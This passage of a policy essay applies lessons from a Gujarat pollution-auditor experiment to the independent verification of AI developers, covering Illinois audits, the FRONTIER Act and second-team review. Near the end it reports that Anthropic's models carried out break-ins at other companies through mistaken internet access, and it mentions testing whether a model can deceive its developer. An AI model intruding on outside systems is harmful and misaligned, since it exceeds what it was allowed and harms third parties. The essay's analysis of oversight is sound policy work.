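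The Beim report may not have changed much. Hockett (2014), a specialist in financial regulation, testified to senators who were looking into whether recommendations like Beim's had been carried out. Bloomberg News reported that a later plan to loosen the ties between banks and their in-house examiners came to nothing.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on making outside checkers more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its high-polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits. The plants chose and paid their auditors, often for less than the required measurements would have cost, so some auditors were probably making up their numbers.

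Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
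- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also checked some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare honesty under the two systems.

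| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants. They had reason to worry about accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

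The experiment can't show which measure had the largest effect, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They argue that the measures depend on one another. A higher fee wouldn't stop a plant from paying extra for a favourable report, and rechecks would be less effective if auditors still had to please plants to get hired. They have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

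Rotation wasn't enough. The old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect other plants to hire it.

Most of the plants in the experiment were small or medium-sized textile factories, and their auditors had a financial reason to report favorably on them. The experiment did not test the effect of prestige. It is strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and rechecks an auditor can reduce financial pressure, but extending that result to auditors in awe of a famous company is only an inference. Rechecks seem the most likely to help there too, because a second measurement can expose a lenient auditor whatever the reason for the leniency.

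The auditors in Gujarat earned their bonus for matching the engineers' readings and also had no orders to prove the plants wrong. An auditor who exaggerated pollution could lose money too. An AI overseer that paid its second team for each fault reported would encourage that team to invent faults. Paying for accuracy avoids this, provided somebody can establish the right answer later.

### Who would hire the AI verifiers?

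Most arrangements for checking AI developers resemble Gujarat's old system in at least one respect.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, or the regulator by decertifying the auditor |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Not the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | Donors, with free model use from developers | Anthropic |
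| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | Probably the developer, by hiring another auditor next year |
| Proposed federal verifiers | The developer, from licensed organisations | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, or the government by revoking the licence |

The idea of licensed private verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. In her "regulatory markets", developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters say private specialists understand AI better than legislators do, and that competition would push them to keep their standards up to date.

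*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the Institute for Law & AI in AI Frontiers, describes these proposals and criticizes a weakness they share. Developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Prestige could make this worse. A verifier that works for a world-famous lab can use the lab's name to attract other clients, so losing the lab's business could mean losing more than the fee.

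Connecticut has created a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers defend themselves in court. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a finished report before the government saw it. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records on request, and the report would have to describe any important limits on access.

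The bill tries to discourage leniency by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier loses its independence from the AI industry, or if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. Verifiers would also have a good reason to report problems in writing, because in the second case a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

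But the threat is weak if the government learns of poor work only after something goes wrong. If a lenient verifier had a 2% chance each year of being exposed by an accident, it would have about a 90% chance of keeping its licence for five years, while collecting fees and winning clients. Random rechecks would give much faster feedback. If a verifier made ten false statements and the government rechecked a fifth of its work at random, the government would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one.

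Congress could bring the bill closer to the Gujarat experiment by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from fees it collects from developers. With only a few verifiers, though, the department couldn't make the assignments completely random, because it would have to avoid pairing verifiers with close friends or former employers. Developers would also object to verifiers who move between rivals and know their secrets.

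The bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the AI whistleblower bill, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois goes further than any other state in requiring developers to pay for outside checks. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the state's AI safety law and to assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

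McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the results. That rules out the crudest form of pressure, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

The law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). An official who has received the employee's letter about the log files might need to know whether the auditor looked at those logs, and the redacted version might leave that out. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a prosecutor with a subpoena might still be able to get it.

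Still, a compliance audit suits that letter better than a test of the model would. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom's team describes independent verification as a "crash test" of the product, not an audit of whether a lab kept its word. A crash test could reveal that a model is dangerous, but it couldn't show which version the developer had tested in April. The FRONTIER Act would require a separate annual compliance audit, though the developer would choose that auditor too.

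### Outsiders with money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI would rather make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that trusts a developer too much could lose its own money. On its website, LawAI, the institute compares this to fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street has more reason than the owner to encourage it.

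However, an insurer can penalize poor safety only if it can detect it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't tell which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. An insurer that can't verify safeguards might defer to a famous developer's reputation and charge it less.

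Insurers would therefore still need verifiers, but they could hire the verifiers themselves. The developer would then no longer choose the verifier, and the verifier would have a client that wants to hear about problems. Large business customers could do something similar. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, suggests in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that these customers may start to demand audits before they buy AI models.

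Brundage's institute, which promotes independent audits, shows how hard it is to find funding without ties to developers. One of its funders is Coefficient Giving, and Gyges criticised that funder's links to Anthropic's investors in METR's case. The institute also takes money from current and former staff of frontier developers. Brundage says these employees "would love to see more accountability". He may be right, but the institute could answer critics more easily if it didn't accept donations from them.

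Short sellers and analysts who hope for SEC whistleblower awards don't need a developer to hire them. Their problem is getting officials to listen, as Markopolos and the short sellers who doubted Wirecard found.

### Finding enough experts to disagree

The shortage of qualified people is a serious objection to any second team. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the technical talent already exists, but a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation doesn't. They list METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms. Freedman runs Fathom, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Three of these organisations already work with Anthropic or OpenAI, and if METR checks both companies, few people are left who could check METR.

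A legal requirement could create demand for experts and eventually lead more people to train, but that would take years. Until then, rechecking part of an evaluation takes far fewer experts than repeating all of it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, so rechecking a fifth of it might take five or six weeks. Some of that work wouldn't need a leading researcher. For example, comparing 50 randomly chosen logs with the released model is much easier than designing a new test of whether a model can deceive its developer.

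### Arguing with the file, not the company

An evaluator that needs the developer's consent could also lose access by being hostile. Even a regulator that can demand records gets more from staff who want to help, since an angry employee can answer every question truthfully and still volunteer nothing. The New York Fed's examiners therefore had reason to value good relations with bankers.

An overseer can reduce this problem by dividing the work between two teams. One meets the developer and collects the evidence, while the other has no contact with the developer and checks the file for claims that the evidence doesn't support. The developer's charm and famous offices have less effect on the second team because it sees only the records. That team may miss an explanation that a conversation would make obvious, so it should send its questions through the first team and get the answers in writing.

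OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic discovered three break-ins at other companies, which its own models had carried out some months before because a contractor had given a test environment internet access by mistake. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody had detected the break-ins when they happened. A second team whose job was to find undisclosed incidents might have reviewed the records sooner.

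Over time, the second team's review could become a ritual in which it raises the same few objections, the first team answers them, and everyone signs. An agency could watch for this by recording how often an objection leads to a new request for evidence. If none ever does, either the first team is unusually good or nobody is taking the second team seriously.

An AI regulator could distinguish between these explanations by planting errors. Duflo and her colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes what an inspector is supposed to observe and checks whether the inspector reports the change. The regulator could add two or three logs from the wrong model version to the copies it gives the second team, and remove them before anyone accuses the developer. If the team misses them, it probably isn't reading the logs. If the team reports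 them and its managers close the file anyway, hiring more dissenters won't help.
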